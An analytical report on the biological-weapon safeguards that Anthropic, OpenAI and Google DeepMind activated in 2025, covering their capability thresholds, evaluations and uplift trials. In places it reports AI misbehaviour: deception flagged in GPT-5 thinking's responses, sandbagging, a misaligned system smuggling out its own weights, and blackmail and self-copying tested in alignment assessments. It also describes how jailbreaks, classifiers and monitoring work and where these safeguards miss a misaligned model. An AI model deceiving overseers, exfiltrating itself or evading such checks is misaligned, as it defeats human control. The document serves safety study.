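# Biological safeguards activated by AI developers in 2025 as evidence of which AI risks come first

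## How developers' capability thresholds work

Between May and August 2025, the leading AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against its use in making biological weapons. None of them could rule out that its model would give real help to someone trying to make such weapons. The companies also reported that these models had not reached their thresholds for automating AI research or undermining human control. This pattern suggests that danger from people who misuse AI arrives before danger from AI systems that act on their own against their operators' wishes. Whether the companies' decisions support that claim depends on what they were measuring and what they had promised to do when a measurement was unclear.

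Each company had written down its promises in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, nine of which use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed beforehand, at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The thresholds are meant to limit risk, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk and can serve as a proxy for it. An estimate of risk would have to cover how many people want to carry out an attack, how competent they are and how often they get caught.

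### The three frameworks in mid-2025

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May ties its capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It sets thresholds for autonomous AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Until 14 May, all of Anthropic's models had run under ASL-2, the default. ASL-3 consists of deployment measures, which stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, and security measures, which stop outsiders from stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

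OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Several abilities that bear directly on loss of control, including undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on tests), are left outside the scheme as "Research Categories". OpenAI wanted more research on these before treating them as full categories, so in 2025 it had no threshold for models undermining their overseers.

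Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2.0, 4 February 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Most of the CCLs concern misuse. A shorter section, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory, covers "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control.

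The table gives the lowest threshold of each kind and the safeguards that go with it. The security levels in the last column are from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | CBRN-3: ASL-3 deployment and security measures | High: misuse safeguards before release, security controls | CBRN uplift 1: reviewed safety case for release, security level 2 |
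| AI research | AI R&D-4: ASL-3 security measures, written case on misaligned goals | High: security controls | Machine Learning R&D uplift 1: reviewed safety case for release, security level 3 |
| Undermining human control | No threshold | No threshold | Instrumental Reasoning 1: automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |

Anthropic's biology threshold and its first AI-research threshold both require the ASL-3 security measures, so a company that adopts ASL-3 because of biology has already done part of what the AI-research threshold would later require. The ASL-3 deployment measures do not overlap in this way, because Anthropic describes them as narrowly focused on CBRN weapons.

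Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced these versions, Anthropic with a *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that includes regular risk reports.

### From a threshold to a decision

All three companies follow roughly the same steps. They define a threshold, test the model, decide whether it needs safeguards, and apply them if so. Anthropic runs its full set of tests when a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested, or when six months of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning have accumulated. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset cutoff scores on every model its framework covers. It can then commission slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold, a test score that should give warning before a model reaches the critical capability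 level (CCL).

Developers combine test scores with human judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, and the group may consider everything it knows, including doubts about the tests. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve a response plan, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

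Developers' capability thresholds leave a lot of room for judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The paper concluded that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. Still, a decision to activate safeguards reflects the judgment of the people who made it as well as the measured capabilities of the model.

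### Uplift, novices and helpful-only models

Biology tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. The most direct way to measure it is a controlled trial, in which researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare their scores. If the internet-only group scores 40 percent and the group with the model scores 60 percent, uplift is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The ratio depends heavily on the internet-only group's score, because when that score is 40 percent, even a perfect score with the model gives a ratio of only 2.5.

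Capability thresholds also depend on the baseline used for comparison. Anthropic compares its models with the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. If the baseline moved with the technology, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last, even if the models had advanced a long way overall. Anthropic says it fixed the year to see how much risk the current generation of models creates, but acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

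A capability threshold also depends on whom the model is helping. The lowest biology thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern novices, a slightly misleading word for people with some technical training. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example, and assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year to spend. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A model may supply a rung that a novice lacks but a trained virologist has had for years, so the same model can give the novice large uplift and the virologist almost none.

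Commercial models usually refuse dangerous requests, so a low test score might reflect refusal rather than inability. Developers therefore prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, to learn what help an attacker could get after getting past the model's refusals or stealing its weights. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to improve a model's performance after its release.

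### Why a passed test can leave the matter open

Most of these tests can show that a model is below a capability threshold, but not that it is above one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that describes the model and its tests, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations. A developer can conclude that a model is below the threshold if it does badly on a rule-out evaluation, while a rule-in evaluation is supposed to show that a model is above it. Anthropic says that most of its tests are rule-out evaluations.

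A model that fails a written quiz on laboratory biology is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through making a pathogen. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports the view of METR's Lawrence Chan that AI companies have implicitly relied on low scores in this way. A perfect score is harder to interpret, because the quiz tests only textbook knowledge, which is necessary for this kind of help but not sufficient. The person using the model may still contaminate the samples, fail to notice, and describe the problem too badly for any advice to help. The developer therefore cannot tell from a perfect score whether the model is over the threshold or well short of it, and a harder quiz would not necessarily settle the question.

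Rule-in evidence costs much more to produce than rule-out evidence because it typically requires trials with human participants. Some tests are designed to provide both kinds of evidence. On one of Anthropic's virology tests, a score under 50 percent rules the model out, a score over 80 percent rules it in, and a score in between calls for further evaluation.

Companies can add safeguards before running expensive studies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of common practice, describes a process in which a developer can first check whether a new model is weaker than one it already considers safe. If it can't establish that, it tests for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks in an attack. If the model has those skills, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or go on to test novices on simulations of long stretches of the attack.

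Under its policy, Anthropic acts as though a model has passed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. The company expected that it might spend "a substantial period" unable to rule out that its models had passed a threshold, even though they were not demonstrably close to one. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A developer may therefore release a model under stronger safeguards without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold.

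Anthropic applies the same reasoning to autonomy. It considers a model to be below both of its AI-research thresholds as long as the model cannot do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person intends and the model helps with, while misalignment is harm caused by the model's own conduct against its developer's intent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) distinguishes the two by who has the bad intent, because they need different defences. A developer can defend against a malicious user by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and restricting access. To defend against a misaligned model, the developer has to improve the training itself and, in case that fails, treat the model as an untrusted insider.

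Misuse and misalignment can occur together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights. Musheno notes that they can also be entirely separate, since an obedient model may be dangerous when someone malicious uses it, while a model may disobey without being harmful.

A model can provide large uplift whatever its own goals are, but the risk from misalignment depends on those goals, which are much harder to test for than knowledge of virology. Developers therefore base their autonomy thresholds on whether a model could do serious damage if its goals were bad. Google DeepMind does this most directly. A model reaches its first threshold for deceptive alignment when it understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can no longer rule out its significantly undermining human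 control. A model without those abilities couldn't do so even if it tried. Google DeepMind expressly takes no position on how likely a model is to try.

Automated AI research is a less direct sign. OpenAI argues that if AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, new abilities could appear faster than people can detect and contain the risks, including loss of control of the system itself. Anthropic's safeguards would require the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the dangers of models "pursuing misaligned goals" if a model could fully replace one of its entry-level researchers.

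The ability to do AI research is also useful to someone who steals a model, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind classified it as a misuse risk, with stolen models as a main concern. By April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company had grouped it with misalignment instead. The autonomy thresholds are therefore an imperfect measure of misalignment. A model can fall below all of them and still deceive its users or cheat on its tasks. A developer that reports such a result is claiming only that the model lacks the means to cause a catastrophe through that conduct.

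### What "first" can mean

The statement that misuse risk comes before misalignment risk is a claim about risk ordering, and people can mean three things by it.

The claim that some AI risks come first can refer to the order in which models cross developers' capability thresholds. That order depends partly on the models and partly on where developers set the thresholds. If a developer sets a low threshold for biology and a high one for AI research, its models will cross the biology threshold first, even if the underlying dangers grow at the same pace.

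Claims about which AI risks come first can refer to the order in which dangerous abilities arrive, such as whether a novice using a model could actually produce a weapon before a model could escape its overseers' control. Developers' capability thresholds are meant to track this order, but only loosely. Google DeepMind writes that it chose its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to be conservative and that it is unclear how far they translate into real-world harm.

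"Coming first" can also refer to the order in which risks cause actual harm. A biological attack requires someone who wants to commit it, materials, a place to work and safeguards that fail. Musheno observes that laboratory guidance from an AI cannot replace biological materials or physical experiments. Models could therefore be able to help with an attack for years without anyone being harmed, especially if the safeguards are good. Harm from misalignment requires no malicious person, and a model with access to important systems might do some damage while still far below every autonomy threshold.

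These orders can differ, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others. The 2025 decisions are most directly relevant to the order of thresholds. But a company that activates safeguards may know only that it could not prove its model was below the threshold.

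## The 2025 decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN threshold. Anthropic could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", so it applied the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action".

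Anthropic had partly decided to use stronger safeguards before it finished testing Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Regardless of what Opus 4 could do, Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to need practice getting them right.

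Test results also contributed to Anthropic's decision. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the biology tests, and some outside specialists reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. It gave fuller and more accurate answers on some topics related to biological weapons, but it still did badly on other key parts of acquiring one. In a trial with human participants, the uplift it provided came close enough to Anthropic's limit that the company felt unable to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

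Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Sonnet 4, so it was not putting those safeguards on every new model by default. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte found that Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4, and participants in the trial gained less from it. The trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one, so Anthropic planned more testing, but it did not expect the result to change. For both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, it also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, which is for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

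Anthropic designed its procedure to err on the side of caution. The company tested versions of each model from several stages of training, including helpful-only versions, and found that some were better at biology and others at cyberattacks or autonomous work. It gave its decision makers the scores from all of these versions, along with a critique by a second internal team. It used the same procedure for biology and autonomy, so the choice of versions to test does not explain why the two verdicts differed.

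Although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon, the published evidence is almost entirely about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results.

After releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was still testing whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic says that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side the model is on. When it announced the decision, the company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

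Anthropic was much more definite about autonomy. It concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold for fully replacing an entry-level researcher, because the model scored well below Anthropic's cutoffs on most of the relevant tests and staff who tried it on their own work agreed that it could not do the job. The results were less clear for the lower checkpoint, which concerns software tasks that take two to eight hours. Opus 4 fell short on one of the two tests for this checkpoint and passed the other, which Anthropic then stopped counting as a valid way to rule out the capability.

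Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks at any safety level. The company tested the models' cyberattack abilities anyway and judged that neither model's were catastrophically dangerous. It also published its first detailed assessment of the models' alignment, which covered topics such as deception, blackmail and attempts by a model to copy its own weights to another computer. The policy had no capability threshold for these either.

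The main new safeguard on Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, language models that monitor users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses of the model into those that were prohibited, those that were harmless, and those that might be legitimate but were relevant to weapons, then generated artificial examples of each.

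Anthropic aimed the classifiers at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. It was not trying to stop someone from learning a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Slower monitoring systems search past conversations for attacks the classifiers missed, and Anthropic pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks through a reward programme. Such testing had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found fixes. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

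The security half of ASL-3 consists of more than 100 controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, mainly by sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

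### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. A model at this level can give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could do this and had chosen a precautionary approach.

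OpenAI reasoned that several improvements, each of which might look minor by itself, could together carry a model over the threshold. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. If the company had only compared each model with the one before, it might have missed the crossing. Anthropic's Opus 4, by contrast, had stood out from its predecessor.

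The gains came partly from the agent's ability to search. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, found that ChatGPT agent outperformed OpenAI's earlier model o3 on tasks that depended on finding and combining sources, and performed at roughly o3's level on tasks that depended little on this. SecureBio thought that the ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

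Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was more emphatic in public. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025), published in *Fortune*, quotes him calling the risk "very real" and saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. But he acknowledged that the company could not say for sure whether the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm.

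Barak also gave a reason for worrying about biology in particular. Nuclear weapon materials are very hard to get, but materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons, so security depends more on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. A language model can supply some of that knowledge. If Barak is right, there is a reason for biology to cause alarm early that is unrelated to where companies set their thresholds.

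According to Nolan's article, the High classification means that the model can give novices meaningful assistance. OpenAI made a weaker claim, saying only that it would treat the model as High.

On autonomy, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent showed no improvement over earlier models on software and research tasks relevant to AI self-improvement. The company did not explicitly state whether the agent was below the High threshold in that category. It did state that the agent was below High in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as o3.

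To meet its commitments for a High model, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It then added a two-stage automated check that covers all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier sends conversations about biology to a reasoning model that classifies whether the answer is safe to show the user.

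Both checks make mistakes. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second caught about 84 percent of the content it should have caught, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI preferred to block too much rather than too little. It also scans conversations for signs of misuse, has biology experts review some of them, and can ban users or report them to law enforcement in extreme cases. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven.

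OpenAI's safeguards went further than its High threshold required. That threshold concerns help for novices, but while the company was preparing the release, its advisers identified a second danger, that the model might help experts create, modify and use known biological threats. OpenAI also took measures against this before the launch.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's first alert of 2025 was about cyberattacks. In June, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on Google's new family of models, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the company's first cyber uplift CCL. A model reaches that CCL if it can cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached it and still struggled with many of the hardest challenges, but Google thought a revised version might reach it within a few months. Google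 responded by testing for cyber abilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

In June, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below the alert threshold for biology. It could give detailed technical information, but it could not consistently help a user through the most difficult stages of making a weapon. Google therefore considered it unlikely that any model developed before the next regular round of tests would reach the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

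Gemini 2.5 Deep Think followed on 1 August, about six weeks after the June report. The model works on several possible solutions to a problem at once, and Google ran its full set of tests because it was so different from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough knowledge about some scenarios and stages of an attack to reach the alert threshold for CBRN uplift, and that Google needed further study to decide whether it had also reached the CCL.

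Google relied heavily on expert judgment for this finding. Eight internal and seven external experts tried out scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances. They thought it would help substantially more than searching the web with some parts of an attack. Google also pointed out that an attacker would still need specialised skills and restricted tools and materials, and that real attempts often fail.

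Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, so it took what it called a "precautionary approach". It prepared a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal council reviewed it before the launch, as the company's framework requires for a model that has reached the CCL.

Deep Think came with measures to stop it from giving dangerous answers and limits on how much each user could ask. Google also set up software to flag suspicious use, and people, including weapons experts, review the flagged conversations. The company can then disable the accounts of users who seriously misuse the model. Its protection of model weights already met the level its framework requires for the CBRN threshold, so it did not have to raise its security.

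Google DeepMind's cyber alert thus came before its biology alert, but the company concluded that neither model had reached the cyber CCL. The first CCL it could not rule out was the one for biology, in Deep Think. Cyber and biology are both misuse risks, so the earlier cyber alert does not contradict the claim that misuse comes before misalignment, but it does count against the narrower idea that biology always comes first. Anthropic could not have raised a comparable cyber alert in May because it had no formal cyber threshold.

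Google's findings on autonomy were the most complete, since it alone had thresholds for undermining human control. It concluded that Deep Think was below both thresholds because the model lacked the required stealth and awareness of its own situation. It also concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but its answer was "likely no" on the lower AI-research threshold, for substantially speeding up AI progress. Google had not measured such a speed-up directly, but reasoned that a model below the alert threshold for full automation was very unlikely to be able to accelerate a large part of the research process. Outside testing for deceptive alignment was still under way when Google published these conclusions.

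### GPT-5 thinking

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August as a system of several models, including a fast one for most questions and a slower one, GPT-5 thinking, for harder problems. It treated GPT-5 thinking as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but it gives a new reason for treating the model as High. It says that GPT-5 thinking "remains on the cusp" of that level and that OpenAI made the decision "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

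Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued that a series of small improvements might already have carried its models over the threshold. In August, it instead placed GPT-5 thinking near the threshold and applied the stronger safeguards mainly because later versions might be more capable. SecureBio found that GPT-5 thinking was broadly similar in biological capability to o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High or applying those safeguards.

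GPT-5 thinking was the first model with the High designation that OpenAI made available through its API, the interface that lets other companies build the model into their own products. OpenAI could not easily tell whether a dangerous request came from the company using the API or from one of that company's customers, so it introduced a label that lets these companies distinguish their users. OpenAI could withdraw access from a company that kept sending dangerous requests and refused to use the label.

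For its other safeguards, OpenAI mostly reused those it had built for ChatGPT agent, including the two automated checks. It had trained earlier models either to answer risky questions or to refuse them, but it rewarded GPT-5 for giving as much help as it safely could, such as a general explanation without practical details. The UK AI Security Institute still found one jailbreak that got past every layer of defence. OpenAI was patching it when it published the system card, and said that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

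The GPT-5 models improved modestly on all of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement but did not meet its High thresholds. OpenAI also placed them below High in cybersecurity. This time an outside group, METR, assessed autonomy and concluded that GPT-5 thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to strategically mislead its developers about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate beyond human control. METR thought these conclusions would probably still hold after some further development of the model. It relied in part on information from OpenAI, such as assurances about how the company had trained the model.

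METR also pointed out that tests shortly before release can come too late for some risks. A company can still add safeguards against public misuse at that stage, but a model that could sabotage AI research, or whose weights someone could steal, would already be dangerous during internal use. If METR had found serious risks of this kind, the best time to act would have passed before it received access.

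OpenAI also found signs of deception, which its autonomy thresholds do not cover. In a sample of conversations representative of ordinary use, its monitoring system flagged deception in about 2 percent of GPT-5 thinking's responses and nearly 5 percent of o3's. Some of these cases were minor. The company called the result concerning and continued to work on the problem.

### What the safeguards protect against

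The safeguards that followed these decisions are designed to stop people from misusing or stealing a model. All three companies assume an attacker would need to consult the model many times over a long period, which OpenAI puts at weeks or months. A company can therefore still stop the attacker after a filter has failed once or twice, because monitoring gives it more chances to detect the misuse and close the account as the questioning continues. Protecting the weights matters because a thief could run the model without the filters.

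Many of these safeguards would do little against a model that was itself the danger. Banning a user does not help if the user has done nothing wrong, and a filter for biological content would not detect a model sabotaging computer code. Limits on how fast data can leave a company's systems might slow a model that tried to copy out its own weights, but Anthropic designed them against human attackers. Google's framework did not yet require the company to monitor Deep Think's reasoning, because the model was below the first threshold for undermining human control.

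The companies took some precautions against harmful conduct by the models themselves, separately from the biology decisions. OpenAI, for example, trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and made it pause on sensitive websites if the user stops watching. These measures address ordinary mistakes and outsiders' attempts to hijack the agent, and OpenAI adopted them without finding that the agent had reached any capability threshold.

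The table sets out what each company found for the four models that it released with extra biological safeguards.

| Developer | Model | Date in 2025 | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | Could not rule out the CBRN threshold | No formal threshold; no catastrophic abilities found | Below the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher |
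| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | Below High | No improvement on self-improvement tests; no explicit verdict on the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided | Alert threshold for uplift reached, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro; CCLs not reached | CCLs for undermining human control and automating AI research not reached; CCL for accelerating AI research "likely" not reached |
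| OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | 7 August | Treated as High, mainly for "organizational readiness" | Below High | Below High for self-improvement |

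## The developers' biology tests

Most of the biology tests behind these decisions consisted of written questions for the models. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the tests in the companies' latest reports as of June. Question sets that a computer can grade made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. The others included open-ended questions and sessions in which specialists questioned and assessed a model. Anthropic and OpenAI also ran experiments in which people worked on a task with or without a model. These experiments come closest to what the biology thresholds describe.

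### Written questions

All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet. In the hardest format, a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat that score before Opus 4 came out, and every model that OpenAI compared in August beat it too.

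Anthropic therefore called the test saturated. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was only 43.8 percent, by o3. The VCT can still show which of two models is better, but it can no longer rule out that a leading model has reached a biology threshold.

Anthropic's other tests gave conflicting results. The table shows the main ones for which it published both a line and a score.

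| Anthropic's test | Line | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | Beat experts on 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 72% |
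| Planning trial | Uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold on the weapons questions and on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biology research. Anthropic considered the weapons scores unreliable because people had graded the answers. It had also said when it released Sonnet 3.7 that LAB-Bench was no longer a valid way to rule out dangerous capabilities in a model.

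In the long virology tasks, the model works through a multi-stage process and can use software tools. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first task, above the 80 percent threshold meant to show that a model had the dangerous ability. That was its best result in five attempts, so its typical performance may have been lower. Anthropic said only that the results on the two tasks increased its level of concern.

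OpenAI measured its models against scientists with PhDs. In one test, 19 of them read descriptions of failed experiments and explained how to fix the procedure. The median expert scored 42 percent, and a consensus of the experts scored 54 percent. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent did best among its models, but it reached neither score. OpenAI had earlier reported 43 percent for a version of o3 that could search the web, but that score dropped after OpenAI did more to exclude cases in which the model might have found the answer online.

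A second OpenAI test used multiple-choice questions about things that scientists usually learn only by doing the work or knowing the right people. Every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63 percent, but none reached the consensus score of 80 percent. The models therefore did better than most experts on this test, although they had done worse than a typical expert on another test of laboratory problem-solving. The multiple-choice format may partly explain the difference, since recognising a correct answer is easier than writing one.

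For GPT-5, OpenAI added a harder test called TroubleshootingBench. Published procedures may be in a model's training data, so OpenAI asked scientists to write down ones they had used themselves, and to change several steps if they had started from a publication. The scientists then wrote three questions for each of the 52 procedures, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as an approximate threshold. GPT-5 thinking scored highest of the models, but only one percentage point above o3.

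Google DeepMind used three public benchmarks, including an earlier version of the VCT. It shuffled the answer choices over 100 runs of each benchmark so that a model could not gain from favouring a particular position, such as the first option. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on all three.

Written tests are most useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities when models do badly on them, and by mid-2025 the leading models were doing well on most. Ho and Berg consider high scores on the VCT more worrying than high scores on the other benchmarks, because its questions cover practical virology. They doubt that LAB-Bench scores are as informative. In one part of LAB-Bench, models have to find errors inserted into published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

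### GPT-5 thinking, o3 and Grok 4

SecureBio tested three models on several of its question sets: OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking, OpenAI's earlier o3, and xAI's Grok 4. The table gives average percentage scores over ten runs. Each model's scores varied from run to run, with standard deviations of about 1 to 4 points.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
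| VCT | 41.4 | 42.0 | – | 22.6 |
| VCT, text only | 46.0 | 44.8 | 45.8 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | 37.4 | – |

GPT-5 thinking averaged 48.8 percent, o3 49.1 percent and Grok 4 46.6 percent on the four tests that all three models took. Grok 4 was clearly weaker on World-Class Biology, which covers rare specialist knowledge, but it had the highest score in molecular biology. All three models beat the human experts in every available comparison.

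The results were much the same on longer tasks, for which SecureBio used helpful-only versions of the two OpenAI models. On one long design task, GPT-5 thinking scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830. On a task to automate laboratory work, GPT-5 thinking scored 0.15, while o3 and the human participants both scored 0.22. The released version of GPT-5 thinking refused every request in these longer tests.

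These scores alone cannot explain why OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as High after keeping o3 below that level in April. OpenAI's model also did not stand out from competitors' models in the biological knowledge that SecureBio measured, since an xAI model scored in a similar range.

The evidence of a real improvement was stronger for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released between o3 and GPT-5. SecureBio gave it ten World-Class Biology questions and it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked questions that depend on searching the literature and o3 usually gets wrong. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the agent can do anything new, but it exaggerates the overall difference between the models. SecureBio also gave the agent 15 hard VCT questions, chosen because o3 usually failed them, and the agent failed them too.

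While SecureBio was running some of the other tests, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. It then scored lower than o3. SecureBio's finding that the agent was more useful to a malicious person was therefore based mainly on a few search-heavy questions and on its specialists' impressions, including those of two virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent.

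### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic went further than the other companies in testing what people could do with its model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic as the only one that had reported such a trial.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The others could also use Claude without its safeguards and with its extended reasoning and research tools. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms and gave them no hints about how to use the tools. Deloitte's specialists graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

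On average, the control group scored 25% ± 13%, the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier trial.

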